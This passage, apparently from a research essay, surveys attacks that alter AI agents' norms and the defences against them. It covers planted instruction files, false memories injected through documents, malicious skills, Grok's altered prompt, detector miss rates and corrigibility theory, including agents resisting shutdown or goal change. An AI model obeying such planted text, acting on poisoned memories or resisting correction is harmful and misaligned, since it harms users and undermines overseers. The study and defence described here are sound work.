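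Opus's caution has some merit, because an agent that deletes any order it finds suspicious might delete a legitimate one. But the planted order stays in the file for the next model that reads it. Gadgil and colleagues point out that a user close to a usage limit may switch to a weaker model. Haiku exposed the key in six of its ten first sessions and all ten later ones. By the later sessions, the project already contained a program with the malicious code, which seems to have made the order look normal.

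### An experiment that found almost no effect

Santos de Moura and colleagues also planted malicious instruction files, but found no clear effect. Their files presented removing safety checks from a program as good engineering practice. A mild version recommended this and a forceful version insisted on it. Three combinations of agent and model completed 36 programming tasks with each version and without any file. The researchers tested whether an input known to crash the vulnerable program still crashed it.

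The share of secure programs changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. In 204 pairs of programs, one written with a file and one without, 30 pairs had exactly one secure program. The secure program was the one written without the file in 15 of these pairs and the one written with it in the other 15. If the files had worked as intended, the program written without the file should have been the secure one more often.

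This does not show that such files are harmless, because each agent did each task only once per version, and a change of fewer than six tasks, or about 17 percentage points, could have been chance. An effect as large as the one Wang, Jiang and colleagues found would have been obvious, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

Much of the disagreement may arise because the attackers asked for different things. An agent either follows a specific order such as "Use this package" or doesn't, but it has to decide what general advice such as "Don't add unnecessary checks" means for each line of code. The care robot might similarly obey a forged rule to withhold one medicine but hardly change its behaviour after reading that nurses worry too much about missed doses. Another possible reason for the disagreement is that Santos de Moura and colleagues wrote their files by hand with help from a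 language model, and did not refine them through repeated automated attacks on an agent.

The researchers also checked whether the agents told the user about the file. Claude Code named it in about two thirds of its final messages. In one case it wrote that it had left out the checks because of the file and warned that bad input could crash the program. The other agent, OpenCode, which ran Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, usually mentioned the file only in its reasoning, which a busy programmer is unlikely to read.

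Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. In one session, DeepSeek described the file as "an adversarial instruction trying to make me write unsafe code" and decided to ignore it, but still wrote an insecure program. The agents called the file an attack in 18 sessions. Compared with the same tasks without a file, three of the programs went from secure to insecure and two went the other way. Only four of the 18 final messages mentioned the file.

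### Scanning instruction files

Agents often obey planted instructions, so a scanner could check each file before an agent loads it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested five existing prompt-injection detectors on 100 legitimate instruction files and on copies of them with a malicious passage added.

| Detector | Malicious files missed | Honest files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
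| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

Detectors of this kind normally look for instructions where there shouldn't be any. This is not much use for an instruction file, which consists of instructions. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to judge the file, caught more malicious files than the other detectors but also flagged a third of the harmless ones.

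PIShield has the best balance, but its false alarms would still be a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that one shared file in a hundred is malicious. Out of 10,000 files, PIShield would catch 79 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A programmer would see about 14 false alarms for every real one and might soon start ignoring the alarms.

### False memories

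An attacker may be able to change an assistant's saved memory without access to it. Pulipaka and colleagues hid requests in documents such as news articles and legal filings to try to make an assistant reading them save a false memory about its user. They tested six models with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. For the attack to work, the assistant has to save the memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it.

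Most of the models readily saved the false memories. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false memories about preferences or behaviour in 64% of cases, and the other five models did so in 89% to 99.8%. Claude saved memories meant to cause an action, such as sending files somewhere, in 6.5% of cases, and the others did so in 67% to 97%. The rates were mostly lower when a separate program decided what to save, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's were still 86% for the first kind of memory and 83% for the second.

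A false memory mattered mainly when the user later asked about something related. The system retrieved it for at least 90% of related requests, compared with 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. When the memory was retrieved for a related request, the model acted on it in 42% to 85% of conversations and 60% to 89% of agent tasks. This is hard for users to notice because the assistant still seems to be helping with what they asked for.

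When the researchers combined all three stages, related requests led to the attacker's intended result in 41% to 74% of conversations and 3% to 66% of agent tasks. Unrelated requests did so at most 5% of the time. The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product saved the false memory in 24 cases. But they had chosen attacks that had already worked, so the test shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

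The software around a model strongly affects how often it saves false memories. GPT-5.5 saved almost all of them in a setup modelled on OpenAI's own, but fewer in setups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's. Differences in software may also help explain why Gadgil and colleagues had less success with the same approach. They briefly tried to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own instruction files by showing them hostile outside text, and found that it did not work easily. They suspect that the agents treat these files as more privileged than other text.

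Other studies differ on how serious the threat is. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and corrupted their behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases. Memories that came from tools or other agents did more damage than those that came from users. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises an influential earlier experiment for testing its attack in idealised conditions. In that experiment, the attack reportedly planted its memories more than 95% of the time.

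### Telling an assistant what not to remember

The simplest defence is a line in the system prompt that tells the assistant to ignore any request in a document to save a memory. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, this cut the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Pro saved false memories about behaviour from 89% to zero, but it cut GPT-5.4's rate only from 99% to 97%. With an automatically optimised version of the line, no model saved more than 6% of the false memories. But when the researchers adapted the attack to the new wording, Kimi K2.6's rate rose to 65%.

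They also put markers around outside documents to show that they were untrusted. Combined with the simple instruction, this kept four of the six models below 4%, even against the adapted attack. It failed for DeepSeek, which still saved 68% of the false memories from the original attack. A company can't assume that a defence that works for one model will work for another.

Security may also conflict with usefulness. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that an agent that saves and retrieves memories freely does better at long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. In the paper's tests, existing defences against prompt injection protected memory only partly.

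### An assistant with real accounts

Wang, Tu and colleagues studied OpenClaw on a working computer with a real email account, files and a payment service in test mode. They wrote 12 scenarios in which the assistant could do serious harm, such as sending private documents to a stranger or refunding all recent payments. They compared four conditions. In one, nobody had altered anything. In the others, they had planted a false claim, altered a file about the assistant's identity or its owner, or installed a malicious skill. A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent a particular job, with written instructions and sometimes a program. The table shows how often the assistant did the harmful act without asking for confirmation, averaged over five runs:

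| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Altered identity file | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |
| False claim | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |

In one case, the researchers planted a memory that the owner regularly issued refunds. When somebody later asked for "the usual refund pass", the assistant refunded a batch of payments. Without the memory, it treated the same request as an important financial decision and asked first. In another case, they added a false backup address to the owner's profile. The assistant still identified the login details it was uploading as sensitive, but it treated the destination as approved by the owner.

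This experiment also directly measures how much more often models act on a false claim when it persists in memory. In half of the false-claim cases, the claim was only in the current conversation, and in the other half the researchers aimed to put it in the memory file. Opus 4.6 acted on 40% of the claims in the conversation but 80% of those already in the file. For GPT-5.4 the difference was negligible, at 83% and 85%.

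These rates assume that the attacker already has a way to send text to the assistant. The researchers planted many of the false entries by messaging the assistant through an app, as its owner would, and telling it to update its files. An outsider would need to get into that channel or find another way to deliver the text. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a false entry can do than of how easily an outsider could plant one.

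Wang, Tu and colleagues tested several defences on Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model overall. Adding safety principles to its operating rules reduced the harm from altered identity files from 85% to 49%. A security skill that made the assistant go through a checklist before acting reduced it to 9%. But malicious skills still succeeded in 64% of cases, because some contained a program that ran without the model reading it. Opus 4.6 acted on only 3% of the malicious skills that relied on written instructions, but ran all the malicious programs.

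They also tried to protect the files by telling the assistant not to change them without the owner's approval. This reduced successful alterations from 87% to 5%, averaged over the four models. However, it also blocked almost all legitimate updates, such as a new phone number for a contact. The assistant had accepted all of these before, but with the new instruction no model accepted more than about 13%. In real life, some of the blocked updates might only have been delayed, since the owner could approve them later. The protection was also only an instruction, so the model was still able to write to the files.

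Attackers can also use skills against coding agents. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang et al. (2026) tested whether a malicious skill file could make Google's Gemini CLI and Qwen Code run a harmful command, with about 2,800 tests on each agent. Gemini CLI was substantially easier to exploit. They counted an attack as successful if the agent showed that it intended to run the command, even if it didn't run it.

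### Grok's altered prompts

The best-known case of an altered system prompt involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and Grok was answering normally again after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The Decoder reported that xAI had restored the previous version of the prompt.

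xAI said that the change violated its policies and that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompts. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the remedies it announced. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

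The second remedy suggests that the person responsible was an employee. If so, the case resembles the technician who uses his password for the robot's maps to edit its medicine rule. But this comparison depends on xAI's own account, and heise online noted that the company did not explain how the person got such extensive access. If that person had the authority to make the change and xAI disowned it afterwards, the change was a bad decision but not tampering.

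It was also the second such case in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that Grok briefly censored certain sources in February 2025. xAI blamed that change on an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. By May the company had a review process, but someone could evidently get around it.

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious lines, but they would need some form of attestation to confirm that Grok reads the published text. Watching Grok's answers helps only if the change has a visible effect. The May edit was easy to notice because Grok kept bringing up the same subject in unrelated conversations. If somebody had made Grok recommend one credit card slightly more often, users probably wouldn't have noticed.

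### Malicious packages and skills

Outsiders can alter agents' files through the software that people install. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by the technology company Cisco, in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory files. The change affected every project on the computer and survived a restart. Anthropic closed this route in version 2.1.50. The demonstration is not evidence that criminals had used it.

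A campaign on ClawHub, a public collection of skills for agents, went further. According to Gadgil and colleagues, the security company Snyk found malicious skills there that altered the files defining an agent's character and holding its memories, so that the attack would persist. Wang, Tu and colleagues also cite a report by another security company, Koi Security, which counted 341 malicious skills. That count doesn't show how many agents were altered, since some of the skills may never have been installed, and a malicious skill can steal data without changing an agent's standing instructions. But uninstalling one of the skills that Snyk described would not be enough to restore an agent, because the lines the skill added to the agent's files would still be there.

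## How can stored norms be protected from unauthorised change?

A digital signature lets a system detect any change to its stored norms, as long as the system checks the signature whenever it loads them and nobody has stolen the signing key. NVIDIA began signing its AI models in 2025 and is now experimenting with signed instructions for agents. But a signature can't show that the approved norms are good or that the system's information is accurate. Operators therefore also need to limit who can change the norms, keep a record of changes and test how the system behaves.

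### Encryption and the ethics ticket

In his 2018 Robohub article, Winfield suggested two technical defences for a robot's ethical rules. One was strong encryption, which scrambles the rules so that only someone with the key can read them. The other was authentication, in which the robot contacts a secure server to confirm that its rules are genuine. In 2016, he had described a version of this check in which an "ethics authentication server" would send the robot a "cryptographic ethics ticket" to enable its ethics functions.

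Encryption alone is a weak defence against tampering, because it is designed to keep data secret. With some common kinds of encryption, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the original. Suppose the care robot's rule on withholding medicine has the value 0, for "prohibited", while 1 means "required". In the standard code for text, the characters 0 and 1 differ by a single bit. An intruder who knew the position of that character could flip the bit without being able to read the file, and the robot would then decrypt a rule that requires it to withhold medicine. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a check for changes. However, the robot needs the key to read its rules, so an intruder with full control of the robot may be able to find the key.

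The ticket is a more direct defence, but only if it depends on the contents of the rules. A server that checked only the robot's identity would also issue a ticket to a robot with altered rules. The robot also needs a connection to the server, which it may not have in a lift or a basement.

Winfield doubted that either defence would deter the most determined hackers, especially those prepared to steal keys.

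### When the check fails

Vanderelst and Winfield wrote in their 2016 preprint that a failed authentication would disable the robot. In Winfield's 2018 article, it would disable only the ethical rules, and the robot would keep running without them. Winfield did not explain the change. Security engineers call the first response failing closed and the second failing open, and both have serious drawbacks.

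A driverless car that failed closed by stopping abruptly on a motorway could cause a crash. It would be safer to run the check before the car sets off and, if a later check fails, to have the car pull over and park. Failing open for those few minutes may be less dangerous than stopping at once, because the car can still steer and brake without its explicit ethical rules. But if the car could keep driving this way indefinitely, an attacker could disable the ethical rules of a whole fleet just by blocking its connection to the server.

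A shop's chatbot can usually fail closed with little harm, since customers can wait or phone the shop. If it failed open and answered without its system prompt, it might promise refunds the shop doesn't offer. Silence from a therapy assistant could be dangerous, so the assistant should at least display an emergency number.

The care robot is a harder case because if it fails closed, the residents don't get their medicine, which is what the attacker wanted. But a nurse is much more likely to notice a robot that has stopped in the corridor than one that makes its rounds and withholds the pills, and she can then hand out the medicine herself.

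Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, describes a proposed signature check for KServe, an open-source platform that runs AI models on servers. In strict mode, the server refuses to start if the model's signature is wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashes. If the server accepted models without signatures, an attacker who controlled the storage could get past the check by deleting the signature. Kliukovkin accepts that strict mode also lets an attacker keep the service offline by damaging its files. A second mode warns the operator but starts the model anyway. Kliukovkin says this mode provides no protection and intends it for a limited period while operators introduce signatures.

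### Signing a file of three rules

A signature lets the robot check its rules without contacting a server. Suppose the care robot's file contains three rules, in the notation where 0 means prohibited and 1 means prescribed:

- Withhold a prescribed dose that is due: 0
- Give a dose that nobody has prescribed: 0
- Call a nurse when a resident refuses a dose: 1

The manufacturer first calculates the file's hash, a fixed-length number that depends on every character in the file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit number. The same file always has the same hash, but changing a single character changes about half the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

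The manufacturer signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has, because an attacker who changed the file could also replace an unsigned hash stored beside it. The robot has the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

RSA, one of the standard methods, works roughly as follows, with numbers far too small for real use. The public key is the pair 55 and 3, and the private key is 27. If the hash is 8, the manufacturer calculates 8²⁷ and divides the result by 55. The remainder, 2, is the signature.

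Before loading the rules, the robot calculates the hash of the file it has and gets 8. It then cubes the signature, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 8. The two numbers match, so it loads the file.

Suppose an attacker changes the 0 in the first rule to a 1, which changes the file's hash to 13. The signature still gives 8, so the check fails. To forge a new signature, the attacker needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55. With numbers this small, the attacker would soon find 7 by trial and error. Real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and no existing computer could find the answer in a reasonable time.

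The signature protects only what the manufacturer signs. If the order of priority or the definition of "dose" is in another file, an attacker can change that file and the check will still pass. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on language models that uses this gap. Developers often sign a model's weights but not the templates and configuration files around them. Signing all of these files together, and checking them when the model runs, would have prevented the attack.

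The public key and the checking program need protection too. An intruder with root access, like the researchers who broke into Unitree's robots, might replace the public key with their own or remove the check. The manufacturer can prevent this by putting the key and the first checking program in memory that even a root user can't overwrite. Each program then checks the next one before starting it, and the last program checks the rules.

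### Attacks that pass the check

A thief who steals the manufacturer's private key can sign any rules he likes. To make this harder, the manufacturer can keep the key in a hardware device that signs files but never releases the key. The thief must then steal the device or break into a computer that is allowed to use it. The manufacturer can also avoid long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a system in which the signer logs in to get a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Since other people can also get certificates, the check has to confirm who signed as well as whether the signature is valid. A thief could still sign rules by stealing the signer's login.

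An employee entitled to sign may also approve a hostile rule. The robot can guard against one dishonest employee by requiring signatures from two people, much as xAI promised that no employee could change Grok's prompt without review. Sigstore also records signatures in a log, where a company can look for models that an insider signed in its name. But if both signers are dishonest, or neither notices that a rule has become narrower, the robot will accept the file. Cryptography also can't help when a harmful order comes from someone entitled to set the rules, such as the nursing home's manager.

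An attacker can also put back an old file that still has a genuine signature. Suppose last year's rules let the robot skip residents who were asleep, and the manufacturer has since removed that exception. Restoring last year's file would bring the exception back. The usual remedy is to include a version number in the signed file and have the robot reject any number lower than the highest it has received. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes this for agent skills. The robot has to store the highest number somewhere that an attacker can't reset it. The version number won't help if the attacker blocks the update, because the robot then never receives the new number. An expiry date would limit how long the robot could be kept on the old rules, though Kliukovkin lists keeping models up to date as an open question. Kliukovkin also points out that an attacker could substitute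 a different model signed by the same company, so the check should cover the model's name as well.

If the robot checks the file in the morning and reads it again at noon without checking it, an attacker can change the file in between. The robot can detect such a change by checking the file every time it reads it. Hashing a file of three rules takes far less than a thousandth of a second, so a robot like the one in the shell game, which evaluated its actions about once a second, could do this.

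This is much harder for a large language model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) note in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. The model then has to move to the graphics processor that runs it, and someone could alter it on the way. They propose checking the model on the graphics processor, but the hardware needed to attest to the result was not yet available. In Kliukovkin's design, the server checks the model only once, when it starts. If the program that runs the model later restarts by itself, it loads the same files without a new check. The design reduces the risk by giving that program read-only access to the model.

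Cryptography can't verify that information is true. A signature can confirm that a prescription came from the pharmacy's computer, which would stop an outsider from forging one, but not that the pharmacist entered the right dose or that the resident's nephew is really a doctor.

Signed prompts have the same limitation. *A2AS* (2025) proposes attaching a hash to each prompt so that software can reject altered ones. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) also covers the smaller prompts that agents often write for themselves from a user's request. The agent signs each one and includes the signature of the prompt it came from, so an investigator could trace a strange instruction back through the chain. But an agent that mistook planted text for its user's wishes would sign the resulting prompt with its own genuine key, so the proposal also restricts what these smaller prompts can permit.

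### Limiting and undoing changes

An operator can prevent many unauthorised changes by making the rules read-only for every program that has no reason to change them. The operating system enforces this restriction, whereas the instruction that Wang, Tu and colleagues gave their assistant depended on the model obeying it. Storing the rules in permanent memory, which is close to Winfield's idea of hard-coding them, is safer still, but a mistake may be expensive to correct if engineers have to visit every robot.

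An agent that is supposed to learn has to update its files, so read-only storage doesn't suit it. Metere compromises by freezing a skill while the agent is working. The agent can propose an edit, but a person or a fixed policy has to approve it, and the new version needs checking again before the next session.

Read-only access is an example of least privilege, the principle that people and programs should have only the access they need. The technician who maintains the robot's maps should have a password that doesn't give access to its medicine rules. Organisations often give broader access because it is more convenient. In 2023, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* reported that anyone with write access in an organisation on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, could change all of that organisation's models.

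Limits also work only if the software that runs the agent enforces them. A skill's author can list the tools the skill may use. Li et al. (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, found that Claude Code applies this list when it authorises tools, but that Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents doesn't read it. The same skill may therefore be able to do more in one program than in another.

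A change log helps the operator find out what happened when these limits fail. An intruder may try to delete the entry that records his change, so a well-designed log links its entries by their hashes:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the latest entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash stored with the entry before it, and H is the hash function. If the intruder deletes or alters an entry, the hashes after it no longer match. He could recalculate them all if he controlled the whole log, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to another computer. Metere's log also records when the operator refuses an attempt to edit a skill, which could reveal an attack before it succeeds.

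The operator can then roll back to the last approved version, as xAI did with Grok's prompt. If the robot uses version numbers, a legitimate rollback looks the same as an attacker restoring an old file, so the manufacturer has to sign the old rules again with a higher number. The operator must also remove any copies of the hostile rule, such as those in an agent's memory.

Rollback can't undo what the system did in the meantime. Metere distinguishes between actions that software can reverse, such as an unsaved edit, and those it can't, such as sending an email. A missed dose is also irreversible, but the staff could at least use the log to find out when the rule changed and work out which residents were affected.

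### Testing behaviour

Sometimes a tester can't inspect the norms, because they are in a model's weights or on another company's server. The tester can still put the system in situations where the right action is known and compare its behaviour with that of the approved version.

In the shell game, one trial in which the player heads for the correct button would be enough to tell the three robots apart, because the altered line affects every decision the robot makes.

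A narrower change is harder to find. If an altered rule affects one case in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding it (n tests will find it with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ). If the change depends on a secret trigger, as in the poisoned Llama models, random tests will almost certainly miss it. An attacker may also make the system behave well whenever it seems to be under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Testers should therefore vary their cases and make them resemble ordinary use.

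Metere suggests letting a skill act more freely once it has passed such tests. By default, an agent would need approval for every action it couldn't undo, but he expects that people who must approve everything will soon stop reading the requests. The agent needs approval less often if a trusted signer has vouched for what the skill does, or if the skill has also passed tests against simulated attacks. The skill passes only if every effect it has on the outside world matches an approved action in the log, and every approved action in the log matches a real effect.

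Comparing effects with the log would catch a skill that secretly sends an email, but not a robot that withholds medicine, because doing nothing has no effect to compare. Metere's proposal also draws on his own company's software, and he describes how to test it but doesn't report how well it works.

### Signed models

The main standard for signing AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. It lists the hash of every file in a bundle and puts one signature on the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). A developer can include configuration files and datasets in the bundle as well as weights. The standard works with several kinds of key, including Sigstore's short-lived certificates.

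NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, that signed models automatically when authors uploaded them. Neither source reports how many users check the signatures.

Checking a file for changes can add little time. Kliukovkin timed the hashing of a 140 GB file, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. When the server hashed the file during the download, the total time rose by less than 0.1%. When it hashed the file afterwards, the total rose by 53%, from 37 minutes to 57. He did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the design in July 2026.

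A greater difficulty is that people who run models on their own computers usually use a compressed copy, which often comes from a third party. The developer's signature covers only the original. The third party can sign the copy, but a dishonest one could also sign a corrupted copy. To be sure the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression reliably. The problem seems fixable, since Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings for four of the collections and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also tried to detect tampering without an exact match, by looking for differences too large to be accidental, but a carefully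 targeted change went undetected.

### Signed instructions

Programmers usually keep an agent's instruction file with a project's code and record each set of changes as a "commit". A signed commit would show who last edited the file, but most programmers don't sign. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65% of about 400,000 commits that people had pushed themselves. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits. The higher figure may partly reflect the signatures GitHub automatically adds to changes made on its website, which the 2025 study excluded.

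Signing is even newer for skills. In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* still listed a signing system for skills as future work. NVIDIA now signs its own skills with the same standard it uses for its models, but describes this as an experiment. The signature covers the skill's whole folder, including the written instructions and any programs.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends a strict check that fails if anyone has added a file since the signing. But the sample commands in the company's announcement include an option to ignore unsigned files. A user who copied those commands would detect a change to the signed instructions but could miss an extra file an attacker had added. The guide also warns that signing doesn't prove a skill is safe, and NVIDIA scans and reviews each skill before signing it.

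### Attested guardrails

A customer using an online chatbot can't check any files, so she has to take the company's word for what it is running. Attestation can give her better evidence. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular guardrail, a program that checks for unsafe or false content.

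The guardrail runs in a protected part of an Amazon server that the agent's developer can't secretly modify. When the guardrail starts, the hardware calculates a hash m of its code. After each answer, the program calculates a second hash,

d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the user's message and r is the answer. The server signs m and d together with a key that the developer doesn't have. The user can calculate m for herself because the guardrail's code is public, and she can calculate d from the conversation. If both match, the public guardrail produced that answer to that message.

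Jin and colleagues tested this by changing the guardrail's code 10 times, and the signed document and the answer 100 times each. The check detected every change. Running the agent and its guardrail this way took 25% to 38% longer, and producing each proof took another tenth of a second. The server cost only about 18 cents more per hour than a basic one that could run the same agent, but that was 18.5 times as much.

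The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the answer could still be unsafe. The content guardrail in the experiment caught only 54% of unsafe material. A dishonest developer could also study its public code and design an agent to get past it. The user still has to trust Amazon, whose key signs the proof.

The proof also doesn't cover the agent's system prompt, which the developer can keep secret. A company willing to publish its prompt, as xAI said it would with Grok's, could include it in the code the hardware measures.

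## Can a system tell a legitimate change to its norms from a hostile one?

A system can reliably tell a legitimate change to its norms from a hostile one only if it can check something that an attacker can't fake, such as a signature. If it judges by the content of the change or the explanation that comes with it, it will accept some hostile changes and reject some legitimate ones. A blanket policy doesn't solve the problem, because accepting every change lets any intruder who can reach the system rewrite its norms, while refusing every change prevents anyone from correcting norms that are wrong.

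For example, a doctor worried by a blood test might send the care robot a rule to withhold one resident's heart pills, and someone who wanted to hurt the resident might send the same rule in the same words.

Designers usually want a system that is both firm and correctable. *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) proposes ten criteria for judging language models that make morally important decisions, including normative integrity (consistent fidelity to a set of values) and corrigibility (the disposition to accept correction). A model can meet both only if it can tell whose corrections it should accept.

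### Why an agent might protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to protect its goals from change. He assumed that such a system predicts the results of its actions and scores them with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Changing the function would make the system pursue something else, and that future would score badly under its current function, so the system has a reason to prevent the change.

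In one of Omohundro's examples, which is close to specification tampering, an agent loves books until an arsonist alters its utility function, after which it burns them. He expected agents to guard against this by hardening their hardware, storing copies of their goals in several places and using encryption or hashes to detect malicious changes. They would have to be especially careful while updating themselves, since attackers had already disguised malicious programs as updates.

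An operator might choose the same defences, but Omohundro's agent would also use them against the operator. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose owner wants to teach it checkers. The change is harmless, but the robot resists because it considers only how much chess it will play, and learning checkers would mean playing less.

The argument depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that an agent keeps its goals if it foresees the effects of changing them and scores those effects with its current utility function. If it scores the future with whatever function it will have by then, it may prefer to adopt a goal that is easier to achieve. The argument also doesn't apply to a robot that just loads a rule file, because it makes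 no predictions about edits to the file.

### Why correction is hard to build in

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) accepted Omohundro's argument and asked how to build an agent that wouldn't resist correction. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such an agent must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or switch it off, and it mustn't deceive or manipulate them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it builds must also be corrigible.

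"Corrigibility" studies a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its normal goal, U_N, until somebody presses the button, then switch to U_S, the goal of shutting down. If shutting down scores too low, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. It has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming, if shutting down scores too high.

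One proposed solution makes the agent indifferent to the button by adding a correction, f, to the shutdown score:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody does

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

Here E is the expected score, given the action the agent is considering. The correction makes the expected total the same in both cases, so the agent won't sacrifice any progress on its normal goal to make a press more or less likely.

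Soares and colleagues showed that this goes wrong even in a game with one coin. The agent scores 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it can expect 5 if it only watches. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] rises to 10. The correction credits the agent with the same 10 when it shuts down after tails. The agent therefore calculates that building the arm doubles its expected score, even though the arm only ensures that it is shut down whenever the coin lands tails.

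The agent also wouldn't give up anything to make sure that machines it built obeyed the button. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five of their requirements for the shutdown problem. Researchers still use these requirements, and Nayebi (2026) restates them as the definition of corrigibility. He presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than specifying everything that people value.

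Even a perfect solution to the shutdown problem would leave a gap for tampering, because the formulas treat a button press as something the agent observes and don't record who pressed the button. An indifferent agent would shut down for a burglar and would make no effort to keep him away from the button. Soares and colleagues write about "programmers" throughout, but don't discuss how an agent could tell a programmer from someone else using the programmer's keyboard.

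### Two kinds of mistake

A system between these extremes has to accept some changes and refuse others. Suppose that people propose 1,000 changes to a system's norms and 10 of them are hostile. A judge, which could be a person, a program or the system itself, catches 90% of the hostile changes and wrongly refuses 5% of the legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but they show the two kinds of mistake:

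| Proposed changes | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hostile | 1 | 9 |
| 990 legitimate | About 940 | About 50 |

About five out of six refusals are mistakes, because legitimate changes are so much more common than hostile ones. A stricter judge might catch 99% of the hostile changes but refuse 20% of the legitimate ones, or 198 out of 990.

Even one hostile change in 1,000 may be too many, because it stays in force until somebody notices it. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 90% chance in 22. An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts.

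If the system itself judges changes to its norms, its mistakes will be systematic. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, pointed out that an agent learning values while it operates already has some values, and these can bias which new ones it accepts. Suppose the care robot has a mistaken rule that sedatives are always good for restless residents. Judged by that rule, a correction to it would look harmful. The 50 wrongly refused changes would include many of the corrections the robot most needed.

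Tampering makes this bias worse. Once a hostile rule is in force, the robot may use that rule to judge attempts to remove it. A robot with a rule to withhold medicine could treat the nurse's correction as an attack. An intruder who succeeded once could then lock out the legitimate owner.

The system's judgement is therefore more useful for flagging suspicious changes than for blocking them. In the example, a person could review the roughly 59 changes the judge flagged, of which 9 would be real attacks, rather than all 1,000. The system could explain its objection, but the person would decide, as GRACE's Moral Advisor does. This helps only if an attacker can't pose as that person.

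### Ranking instructions by source

A system can rank instructions by who sent them instead of judging the content of each one. The best-known ranking for language models is in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that if two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

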